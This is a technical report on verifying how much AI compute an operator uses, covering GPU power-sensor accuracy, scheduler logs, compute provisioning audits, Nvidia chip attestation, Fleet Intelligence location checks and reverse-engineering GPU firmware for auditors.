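When an operator can't supply activity counters, the usual fallback is power draw. Heim and colleagues suggest using it to estimate how much computing a machine did, but warn that it doesn't rise in proportion to performance. The estimate requires an accurate power reading, and for years researchers accepted Nvidia's readings without checking them.

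Yang and colleagues tested the accuracy of nvidia-smi's power readings on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They wrote a program that switched a GPU between high and low power at precise, regular intervals, then compared this pattern with what nvidia-smi reported. On the 20 or so cards they had physical access to, they could also place an external meter between the power supply and the card and record 5,000 readings per second.

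On the A100, nvidia-smi updated its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covered only 25 milliseconds, so 75 per cent of the running time went unmeasured. The paper's summary extends this finding to the H100, where it is true only of the reading labelled "instant". The H100's default reading is an average over a full second.

Suppose an A100 repeatedly draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and then 100 watts for 75. Its true average is 175 watts, but the reported power is 400 watts if the sampling window falls on the burst and 100 watts if it falls on the quiet part. The window's position depends on when the machine started up, and the user can't choose it. Two identical cards doing identical work could therefore give readings that differ by a factor of four.

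The sensor also has a simpler error. Nvidia's documentation for nvidia-smi listed an accuracy of within 5 watts, but the team found errors of roughly 5 per cent, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia documentation for an error of 5 per cent, so either the company's documents are inconsistent or it has changed them. The error was very consistent for any one card but varied unpredictably between cards, even of the same model, so an auditor could measure it once per card and correct for it.

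The effect on energy figures was larger. When the team ran nine ordinary workloads once each and used the readings uncorrected, the energy totals were wrong by 39 per cent on average. They cut this to about 5 per cent by running each workload many times, inserting short delays to shift it relative to the sampling window, and discarding the first readings. Developers will not repeat a training run 32 times for an audit, but a run that lasts for weeks should average out much of the timing error unless its power draw fluctuates in time with the sensor's sampling.

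Power readings weren't necessarily better on newer hardware. On Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU and a main processor in one package, each GPU reading covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds. The "instant" GPU power reading also included power used by the main processor and probably its memory. An auditor who took the label literally would have attributed the processor's electricity to AI computing.

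A software update can also change what a reading means. On most Ampere-generation cards (though not the A100), the standard power reading was an average over one second until March 2023. One driver version shortened the averaging period to 100 milliseconds, and later versions changed it back. A log that doesn't record the driver version is therefore ambiguous.

Later studies mostly favour a different reading, the total-energy counter, which adds up consumption continuously. An auditor can subtract its value at the start of a job from its value at the end to get the energy used, including any used between samples. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on this counter because one-second averages blur short bursts of work. Wassermann and colleagues also used it in production, reading it once a minute for four weeks on 52 servers with four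 H100s each. The counter presumably still has the 5 per cent error of the resistors.

Finding out whether a chip has this counter can be hard. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes Blackwell-generation server cards for which nvidia-smi's list of fields showed no such counter, but querying NVML directly revealed it. The paper's rule for reporting energy would also suit auditors. Every figure is labelled with the method that produced it, and a zero never counts as a measurement, because a broken counter that returns zero makes a machine look more efficient than it is.

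Comparisons with outside meters have given mixed results. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) paired 13,571 readings from an RTX 5080 desktop GPU with those from a smart plug at the wall. After allowing for the rest of the computer, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt that NVML reported, which is good agreement. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated laboratory meter on a server with four H100s and found that the choice of software greatly affected the readings. Queries through nvidia-smi produced faulty low readings that correlated poorly with the meter.

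If the chips' readings add up to less than the electricity meter shows, a dishonest operator can blame these sensor errors. Without documentation, the auditor has to run experiments to find out whether the errors could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues had to run such experiments, and their results now make this excuse easier to test.

### What a job record holds

Chip readings show that a machine was busy. An auditor checks the scheduler's records to find out who was using it. Clusters use different schedulers, and often more than one layer of software keeps records.

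| Software | What it records about a job | Who can change the record | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm | User, account, start and end times, machines, number of GPUs, outcome | The operator's administrators, in the accounting database | Open |
| Kubernetes | Owner's workspace, program image, GPUs requested, machine | The operator's administrators | Open |
| Run:ai | Project, share of GPUs allocated, use over time | The operator's administrators | Open since October 2026 |
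| Base Command Manager | State and load of machines, with job data from the scheduler it manages | The operator's administrators | Proprietary |

Slurm was built for scientific computing, where departments share a machine and split the cost, so its records are fairly convenient for an audit. Multiplying each job's GPUs by its running time gives chip-hours, and adding these up by account gives a total for each customer. But the basic record shows only how many GPUs a job reserved, not whether it used them. A job that reserved 512 GPUs and then hung has the same chip-hours as one that spent the same time training a model on them. Operators can also set Slurm to delete old records after a fixed period, so before the audit period starts, an auditor should settle how long the operator will keep them.

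Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs in isolated packages called containers, is more common among cloud companies. It was designed to keep services running rather than to keep usage records. Deleting a finished job also deletes its entry unless the operator has set up a separate archive. The entry normally shows how many GPUs a program received but not their serial numbers, which makes it harder to match jobs with chip readings.

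Run:ai works on top of Kubernetes and can divide one GPU among several jobs, so adding up the GPUs that each job used would give too high a total. Base Command Manager installs and monitors the servers of a cluster, and can set up either Slurm or Kubernetes on them. Techzine's *Nvidia acquires SchedMD, developer of workload manager Slurm* explains that Slinky, another open-source project from Slurm's developer, runs Slurm inside Kubernetes. In a cluster set up this way, the same job leaves two records. An auditor can check that they agree, and an operator would have to alter both to hide the job.

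### Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD

Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025 and didn't disclose the price, according to Evertiq's *NVIDIA acquires Slurm developer SchedMD* (2025). Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source, keep investing in it, keep supporting SchedMD's hundreds of customers, and let them run clusters on mixed hardware. In the announcement, it made no commitment about who else would have a say in Slurm's future.

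The promise of openness has some legal backing because Slurm's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone copy and modify the published code. Other developers could continue from the last open version if Nvidia changed course. The more immediate effect for an auditor is that Nvidia now makes the chips, the counters and the most widely used program for recording jobs on large scientific machines. Agreement between Slurm's log and DCGM's readings is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it would be if the two came from unrelated suppliers. This concern is small as long as anyone can read Slurm's code, and it matters only to an auditor who distrusts Nvidia.

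### What open code can't prove

An auditor can read Slurm's source code to determine exactly what a log entry means, including whether the running time counts periods when the job was suspended and whether a job that crashed and restarted appears once or twice. These details can change a total by several per cent. With closed software, the auditor would have to ask the vendor or experiment to find them out.

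An auditor can't tell from Slurm's source code whether a log entry is true. The operator may have modified its copy of Slurm, edited the database afterward, or run the job without Slurm. For example, an administrator can mark 500 servers as under repair, log in to them directly and start a training run by hand. The log will then show the servers as under repair during the run, even though Slurm worked as intended.

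If the operator sends the auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's log (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the log), it can't change that log later without the auditor being able to detect it. The operator can still record false entries on the day, but it has to do so before it knows what the auditor will ask.

### Compute provisioning audits

The most concrete proposal for using these records comes from Avellar and Grunewald, who call it a "compute provisioning audit". It is meant to verify how many FLOP a cloud company supplied to each customer, and has four steps:

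1. The cloud company collects its allocation logs and billing records for the period, along with readings such as utilisation or power draw if it has them.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the hardware formula. If it can't measure utilisation, it assumes a default value or estimates the FLOP from power.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
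4. Twice a year, it sends the results to BIS or to an accredited auditor.

To limit the burden, the audits could apply only to large customers in countries with a high risk of misuse. Because a customer could split its work among several cloud companies, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share information, much as banks do to detect fraud.

The cloud company carries out all four steps. The outside auditor receives a report and supporting records, and the only cross-check compares two sets of data from the same company. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their mechanisms rely to some degree on documents that the exporter or chip owner could falsify, but argue that each check still makes cheating harder. The checks are a reasonable defence against a careless company or a customer with something to hide. If the cloud company is itself part of the scheme, the auditor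 would need to start from the raw records and choose which ones to examine.

The paper was written before US export rules directly covered cloud access. The rule of November 2026 now covers it, but sets its threshold in processing capacity, not in FLOP. Step 1 is more useful than step 2 for applying that threshold, since allocation logs show how many chips a customer could use at once.

Using chip counters and scheduler logs as audit evidence builds on what Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting", which can start from either of two estimates. A theoretical budget uses the hardware a customer rented, its peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. An empirical budget uses measurements, such as activity counters, memory traffic, data sent between machines, or power. The theoretical budget is easier to obtain because every cloud company needs to know what a customer rented,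 and for how long, to bill for it. The empirical budget is more precise but may require the vendor's own tools. Heim and colleagues also recommend tracking the rate of computing as well as the total, to catch customers who split a model's training between cloud companies.

Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data. Customers could disguise their activity in chip and cluster readings by changing how their jobs run, though this would probably slow the jobs down. But the analysis assumes that the cloud company does the checking. If an AI developer owns the cluster, the company that would want to hide a job also runs the billing system. Even when a cloud company owns the cluster, an auditor would first have to learn how the billing figures are produced, because no major cloud company publishes exactly how it measures and bills for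 use.

### Reconciling a cluster's hours

Suppose an operator declares 16,384 H100s and hands over its logs for 90 days. The cluster had 16,384 × 90 × 24, or 35.4 million, chip-hours available. The jobs in the logs add up to 92 per cent of them, which leaves 2.83 million chip-hours without an explanation. At 40 per cent utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, those hours could have supplied:

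2.83 million × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Even an 8 per cent gap leaves slightly more GPU-hours missing here than the 2.788 million DeepSeek reported for the full training of V3. The missing hours equal 1,311 chips running continuously, well above the roughly 758 that exceed the US threshold. With 16-bit numbers, the computation possible in those hours would stay below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold at any realistic utilisation, but with 8-bit numbers, 50 per cent utilisation would be just enough to reach it.

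The innocent explanations for the gap are idle chips, maintenance and faults. Replacing broken chips would account for very little of it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre in which about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At that rate, this cluster would replace about 18 chips in 90 days, losing only about 6,000 chip-hours even if each position stood empty for two weeks. Most of the gap would have to come from servers that were idle or out of service for other reasons. The operator's chip readings could support this explanation. If tensor activity was zero for three quarters of the missing hours, the remaining hours could supply only about 10^24 FLOP. But the operator supplies those readings too, so the auditor needs records held by someone else.

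Billing records are useful when the customers are independent of the operator. The auditor can ask customers for invoices and proof of payment, then compare these with the logs. A paid invoice for hours that don't appear in any log would fill part of the gap, and a logged job that no customer paid for would be suspicious. However, invoices may cover reserved time rather than actual use, and a developer that runs jobs on its own cluster may have no invoices.

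A large secret run should show up in the utility company's electricity records, because idle chips use far less power than busy ones. At their maximum of 700 watts each, 1,311 H100s draw 0.92 megawatts and use nearly 2,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. The auditor can recognise this use only if the declared jobs account well enough for the rest of the electricity. All 16,384 chips together can draw 11.5 megawatts, so if the operator's power readings were 5 per cent too low across the cluster, the error would be 0.57 megawatts, more than half of what the missing chips could draw. Random sensor errors would partly cancel out over so many cards, but an error in shared firmware wouldn't. Unlike a utility bill, meters that the auditor installs can show where in the building the power went.

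An inventory checks the 35.4 million figure itself, which assumes that the operator has only 16,384 chips. If sales and delivery records show that it received 18,000, the other 1,616 chips had 3.5 million hours available, more than the entire gap in the logs. The operator could then account for every hour of every declared chip and still have enough time on the undeclared ones to train another V3.

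## Attestation by the chip vendor and what it proves

Sales and delivery records show how many chips an operator should have. To find out which chips it actually has, an auditor needs evidence that is harder to fake than serial-number stickers or the output of nvidia-smi. Attestation partly meets this need. The chip signs a statement about its identity and firmware, using a secret key that the operator doesn't have. The operator can withhold the statement, but altering it would invalidate the signature.

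### From the factory to a pass or fail

The process on an H100 is fairly well known, because Gu and colleagues intercepted the certificates and signed reports on a working machine. It goes like this:

1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the GPU. Every GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Further certificates link this one to a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself.
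2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware, which means calculating a hash of it. It combines the result with the secret key to derive a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key.
3. The auditor's program sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, so that the operator can't answer with an old report. The GPU replies with a new report and signs it with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware.
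4. The program checks the signature and the certificates. Some of the certificates come from the driver, which the operator could have modified, so the program uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The program fetches Nvidia's reference values for that driver and VBIOS and compares them with the hashes in the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

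An auditor can leave the last two steps to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes how NRAS receives the report, finds the right reference values and returns a signed result.

### Checking a report without Nvidia's service

Nvidia seems to prefer that customers use NRAS, since it titles the instructions *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. But it also publishes an open-source toolkit that can check reports locally, whether or not the GPU is in confidential computing mode. According to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local comparison runs on the customer's side, and only the reference values and revocation answers come from Nvidia. Intel offers a local check within its own attestation service, which depends on Nvidia for the same two things.

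An auditor should check the signed attestation report on its own computer, because the operator could replace a checking program on the operator's server with one that always prints "pass". The auditor can safely copy the report off the server, because the signature stays valid on any computer.

| Check | Can the auditor do it without NRAS? | What it still needs from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| The report is new | Yes, by choosing the nonce | Nothing |
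| A genuine Nvidia chip signed it | Yes | The root certificate |
| The certificates are still valid | Yes | A current answer from the revocation service |
| The firmware matches the reference values | Yes | The reference values |
| The approved firmware does what Nvidia says | No | Firmware source code, which Nvidia doesn't publish |

The reference values come as files, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* shows that users can give the local verifier a saved copy. An auditor could keep dated copies to detect whether Nvidia changed the values for an old version. Revocation answers are harder to save because they go out of date. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

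An auditor who carefully checks the hashes locally can confirm that they match but still may not know which code produced them. In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had already worked out the steps of attestation asked which parts of the driver the measurements covered.

### What a pass establishes

If the auditor trusts Nvidia, a pass shows that a genuine GPU replied and that its firmware matched a version Nvidia had published. This is good evidence for an identity claim. Because every chip has a different key, one chip can't be counted as two, so 16,384 passes with different keys mean there are at least 16,384 genuine chips. This minimum isn't enough for a completeness claim, which needs a maximum. In the earlier example of an operator that received 18,000 chips and declared 16,384, every declared chip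 could pass while the other 1,616 never got a request.

A pass also isn't evidence that the firmware is good. An auditor comparing hashes would have found nothing wrong with the driver version that changed the averaging period for power readings, as long as Nvidia had published reference values for it. The attestation report also doesn't include the job or the customer, so a chip that is secretly training a model can return the same hashes as an idle one.

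*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation also doesn't show where the machine is, and proposes a method that needs no vendor key. The method identifies a GPU by small differences in the timing of its memory and combines this with the machine's location on the network. This would suit auditors who distrust Nvidia, although a timing pattern is a less familiar kind of proof than a signature.

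Despite these limits, vendor attestation is still the best evidence of identity that an auditor can get remotely. Anyone with the right password can edit a scheduler log, but forging a chip's report from a distance requires a key from inside the chip or one that Nvidia has certified, and a dummy server has neither. Gu and colleagues say that taking a chip apart to look for its key would probably destroy it. The equipment is already in place, since H100s left the factory with their keys, and the checks take little time. When *EnclaveX* (2026) added attestation of the running application to the existing checks on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200, the whole procedure took only about 1 per cent longer.

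Researchers with physical access to current server platforms have defeated attestation on them, and an operator always has that access. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a treaty between rival states would have to account for such attacks.

### Nvidia's three roles

Nvidia describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. The confirmation is independent of the operator but not of Nvidia, which issues the keys, writes the reference values and runs the service that compares them. As Gloria Z notes, anyone who can certify a key could in principle produce a valid report for any firmware without having a chip.

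How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. A US official who wants to know whether a cloud company in Malaysia still has its B200s can reasonably rely on Nvidia's signature, with some caution because Nvidia profits from the sales. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* reports that US lawmakers have been asking whether Nvidia did enough to keep its chips out of China. A Chinese inspector checking a data centre in Texas would have much less reason to accept a pass from an American company that answers to the US government.

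Using Nvidia's service also lets Nvidia see part of the audit. Under its terms for attestation services (Nvidia, 2026), the company collects attestation data and may collect IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. But under the same terms, a cloud company that offers confidential computing is not allowed to stop its customers from using Nvidia's attestation directly, so a tenant can check the chips it rents without relying on the cloud company's report.

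### What researchers found in the H100

Confidential computing, the mode that hides a customer's work from the operator, depends on attestation. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server whose memory the main processor encrypts. This virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. After the GPU passes this check, the customer or its software must mark it as ready before it accepts work. In this mode, the cloud company can't describe a customer's job to an auditor because it can't see the job.

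*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, which Gu and colleagues first released in July 2025, tests how well this protection works on an H100. The team read all 16 megabytes of the address range through which the server controls the GPU, in steps of 4 bytes, before and after switching confidential computing on. With it off, about 8 per cent of the locations returned non-zero values. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. Nvidia publishes no list of what these control registers do, and the team asked it to explain why they have to stay readable.

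The researchers also examined the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's management processor. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of these commands but leave most of the labels around them readable, so someone who controls the server can follow the commands' progress and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. The duration of a large memory transfer can also reveal its size. These weaknesses affect the data and commands travelling between the server and the GPU, and the team reported them to Nvidia.

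The biggest gap in the study concerns CUDA, which carries the customer's model weights, data and programs. The team rated six data paths for secrecy and protection against tampering, but could only enter question marks for CUDA on both because the code that implements it is closed. They described how the protection would have to work if it met its stated goals, and labelled this as speculation. They also could not see how the GPU's management processor hands over to its security processor during start-up, which happens entirely inside the chip. An auditor can confirm that an H100 has loaded the approved firmware, but a team of specialists could not establish whether the most important data path is secure.

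### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a service that would let data-centre operators monitor all their GPUs on one screen. The service would be optional and read-only, and Nvidia stressed that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs saw little use for the service against smuggling, since operators with something to hide could decline to install it.

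Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, which is free. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent also collects a signed report from each GPU and sends it to NRAS. The pass or fail result appears on the operator's screen.

The agent's source code is public under the Apache licence (Nvidia, 2026), so an auditor can see exactly what the agent collects. However, the agent needs a proprietary package of the monitoring tool DCGM to run, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. The operator installs the agent and can therefore modify it, as with Slurm. The chip signs the hashes of its firmware but not the utilisation and power readings that the agent sends, so a machine that passes every integrity check can still send falsified readings to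 Nvidia's cloud.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It only monitors Hopper chips such as the H100, although the H100 can produce signed reports, which Gu and colleagues obtained from one in confidential computing mode. On Blackwell, the tool attests only machines that are not in that mode. It would therefore show a cluster of 16,384 H100s without any signed identities, and a Blackwell cluster that protects its customers with confidential computing would need a separate check.

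The operator has a good deal of control over what the screen shows. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that new machines appear as "Unassigned" until the operator puts them in a "compute zone", which might be a data centre or a country. The operator also issues and revokes the codes that enrol machines, and sets how long Nvidia's cloud keeps the data (365 days by default). An outside auditor would want to settle that period in advance and find out who assigned the zones.

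### Location from network delay

A label the operator chooses is poor evidence of location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes another method, which Nvidia developed to estimate a chip's position from the GPU's readings and network delay.

The time a machine takes to reply shows the farthest away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a question to a GPU that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, the answer could arrive after 3 milliseconds. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, it would take at least 26 milliseconds. An answer within 10 milliseconds would therefore place the GPU within 1,000 kilometres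 of Singapore and rule out Shenzhen.

A fast answer proves that the machine is near, but a slow one may be due to distance, a roundabout cable route or a busy network. The method is also too coarse for some borders, since a 1,000-kilometre radius around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. The chip has to sign the answer itself, or the result applies only to whatever computer replied. But signing takes time, and every millisecond adds another 100 kilometres of uncertainty.

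Nvidia hasn't said how precise its estimates are or how it will verify locations during export audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

### From an optional tool to a condition of business

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory in stages. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. At that stage, Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool was monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs by then and that Nvidia would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

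Making the tool compulsory weakens Jacobs's objection considerably. While it was optional, a chip's failure to report wasn't evidence of a problem. If every covered company has to enrol, Nvidia can compare the chips that report with the chips it sold and ask about any that are missing. An outside auditor could do the same only with Nvidia's sales records. How well this works depends largely on what happens to companies that don't comply, and Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

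Nvidia announced the requirement together with its plan to implement the US rule on remote access to chips. That rule depends on who uses the computing, but Fleet Intelligence reports which chip is where. A neocloud in Malaysia might have 1,000 B200s, all enrolled, genuine and in the right building, and rent 400 of them to a company registered in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in China. About 334 B200s are enough to exceed the rule's threshold. Yet the next morning's Fleet Intelligence report would look the same as if a Malaysian university had rented the 400 chips.

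Fleet Intelligence can still do part of this audit by confirming the model and number of chips. Auditors must get the rest from the operator's allocation logs and company records on who owns the tenant. Nvidia has also reportedly told cloud companies to provide at least 51 per cent of their computing services to customers outside China, and the tool can't check whether they comply with that either.

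Vendor attestation is better suited to detecting smuggling. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, over suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. A reliable count would be strong evidence that no chips had left for China, but it would not show whether customers in China used them over the internet.

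### Attesting the workload

Attestation can cover the job as well as the chip. The main processor in a server with confidential computing hashes the software that a virtual machine loads at startup and includes the hash in its own signed report. An auditor who has read that software and can reproduce the hash knows which program started.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the processor's, so that one signature covers both. A separate key server checks the combined report and releases the key for the machine's encrypted disk only if the software matches the expected version, so the disk would be unreadable if an operator changed the software.

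Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use workload attestation to test an AI model whose developer won't show it to the auditor, with test questions that the auditor won't show to the developer. Their protocol has four main steps:

1. An enclave, an isolated and encrypted part of a server, starts from a published software image. It creates an encryption key and attests to both the image and the key.
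2. The developer and the auditor each check this report. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single score. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and puts the statement in a public log.
4. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log. It returns each answer with proof that the audited model produced it.

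The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a GPU running the uncompressed model. The accuracy figures below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Setting | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
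|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the same hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave barely affected accuracy, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute most of the difference from the GPU to the compressed model and a shorter context. The problem is the enclave's cost, which they put in the introduction at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. But the second figure is for the unprotected processor. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

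GPUs with confidential computing should add far less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to be as low as five times, though they noted that the technology couldn't yet protect work spread over several GPUs. Blackwell GPUs remove that obstacle by extending the protection to the NVLink connections between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This kind of audit could therefore, in principle, now cover large models, which need many GPUs.

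The parties still have to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But the model and test are then exposed if any one of these systems fails. And no other vendor can attest to a claim about particular Nvidia chips, because only Nvidia's key is inside them.

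The auditor also has to check that the measurement covers everything that affects the job. If a setting that changes the program's behaviour is outside the measurement, the operator can alter it without changing the hash. Gloria Z cites a review by the security firm Trail of Bits that found weaknesses of this kind in WhatsApp's private AI service.

*Attestable Audits* addresses what Baker and colleagues call subgoal 1.B, checking whether a declared model has the required properties. It doesn't measure how much computing is done. Gloria Z suggests software that could do so by recording the resources each job uses and adding a summary to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Attestation would let the auditor confirm that the approved recording software had started. But an operator could start a second virtual machine on the same server without that software, and the first one couldn't detect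 it.

Even a small share of unrecorded computing can matter. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 FLOP per second, and 1 per cent of this capacity goes to undeclared work. At 10^17 FLOP per second, that work would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days, or about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the auditor relied on attestation to rule this out, every GPU in the building would have to attest that it ran only approved software throughout the period. The auditor would still need another way to count the GPUs.

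## Examining firmware and tools supplied only as binaries

Attestation can confirm that every GPU in a building has loaded the same approved firmware. An auditor who relies on that firmware for power readings or activity counts also has to find out what it does with them. Nvidia doesn't publish the source code, so the auditor must test how the firmware behaves, analyse its machine code, or read the source under a confidentiality agreement with Nvidia.

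| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | After a new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing from outside | How the component behaves in the cases tried | What it does in cases nobody tried | Repeat the tests, which a script can mostly do |
| Analysing machine code | What the program can do, in the parts the analyst has understood | What undocumented hardware does when the program calls on it | Re-examine the functions that changed |
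| Reading the source | How the program works, including rare cases | That the vendor built the running binary from this source | Get the new source, review the changes and match the binary again |

Testing how a binary behaves is the cheapest way to examine it and doesn't require the vendor's agreement. Yang and colleagues tested Nvidia's power sensor without seeing any of the firmware. But a result can be relied on only for the versions tested.

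Machine code contains everything the program does, but it is slow to read. A disassembler turns the bytes back into instructions, and a decompiler turns those into approximate source code, usually without the original names and comments. Even if only a quarter of the 62 megabytes of firmware that Nvidia released for its RTX cards is instructions, there are several million of them. An analyst who reads them all will find places where the firmware writes to a hardware register that Nvidia has never described, and won't be able to tell from the code alone what the register does.

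Source code is much quicker to read than a binary, and the vendor's engineers can answer questions about it. However, a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement to see it can typically publish a conclusion but not the code behind it, so everyone else has to trust the reviewer.

### What experiments have recovered about Nvidia's GPUs

Most of what outsiders know about the inside of these chips comes from academics who wanted to make programs run faster or more predictably. Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs*, were looking for a way to run several programs side by side on one GPU without having them compete for the same processors. They found it like this:

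1. Nvidia's public header files (lists of names and data layouts for programmers) included a field called SM_DISABLE_MASK. No open-source software used it.
2. The CUDA library fills in this field and sends it to the GPU almost at once. The two researchers discovered an undocumented debugging feature in CUDA that let them change the field first.
3. They set different bits and recorded which streaming multiprocessors did the work. On a GTX 1060, each bit switched off one multiprocessor. On a Tesla P100, each bit switched off two, so the field's name was misleading.

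The method worked on all 12 GPUs tested, from 2013 chips to the A100. The researchers also read Nvidia's patents. Because patents can describe things nobody built, they checked the patents against the headers, Nvidia's open-source code and their own experiments. Even then, one unit in the chain that hands out work remained mostly obscure. Software support was more fragile than the hardware finding, since the tool covered CUDA versions 8.0 to 12.1 and one of its functions needed at least version 11.0.

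In *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, Bakita and Anderson derived eight rules for how nine GPUs schedule work. The first, probably the most useful for an audit, is that every operation on the GPU goes through a "channel", a queue of commands that belongs to one program. To test this, they disabled all of a program's channels and tried to start work in various ways. Nothing finished until they re-enabled the channels.

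Bakita and Anderson also showed how easily such rules can be wrong. An earlier team had studied a small Nvidia chip with a single list of channels waiting to run, and assumed that Nvidia GPUs in general worked the same way. Other models have several lists, so work that the team's software was meant to stop could continue on another list. Bakita and Anderson could show that software would fail if it ignored their own rules, but they acknowledge that they could not show the rules were complete. They say many of the measuring tools took years of expert tuning and bug fixing.

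An auditor could build on the channel rule with a technique from *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026). The closed part of Nvidia's driver writes commands into memory and then writes to a register called the doorbell, which triggers the GPU to fetch them. These steps bypass the operating system, so ordinary monitoring misses them. However, the closed part must first get access to the doorbell through the open kernel driver. Yan and colleagues modified the kernel driver so that every write to the doorbell paused the program while they copied the waiting commands. They could then decode the commands with Nvidia's published headers and see, for instance, that CUDA uses different methods to copy small and large amounts of data.

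In principle, the same change would give an auditor a record of every batch of work that programs on a server send to its GPUs, whatever the closed libraries report. The operator would have to run the modified driver, and attestation would have to confirm that it did. But CUDA lets a program already running on the GPU start another without involving the main processor, and the doorbell record would presumably miss the second program.

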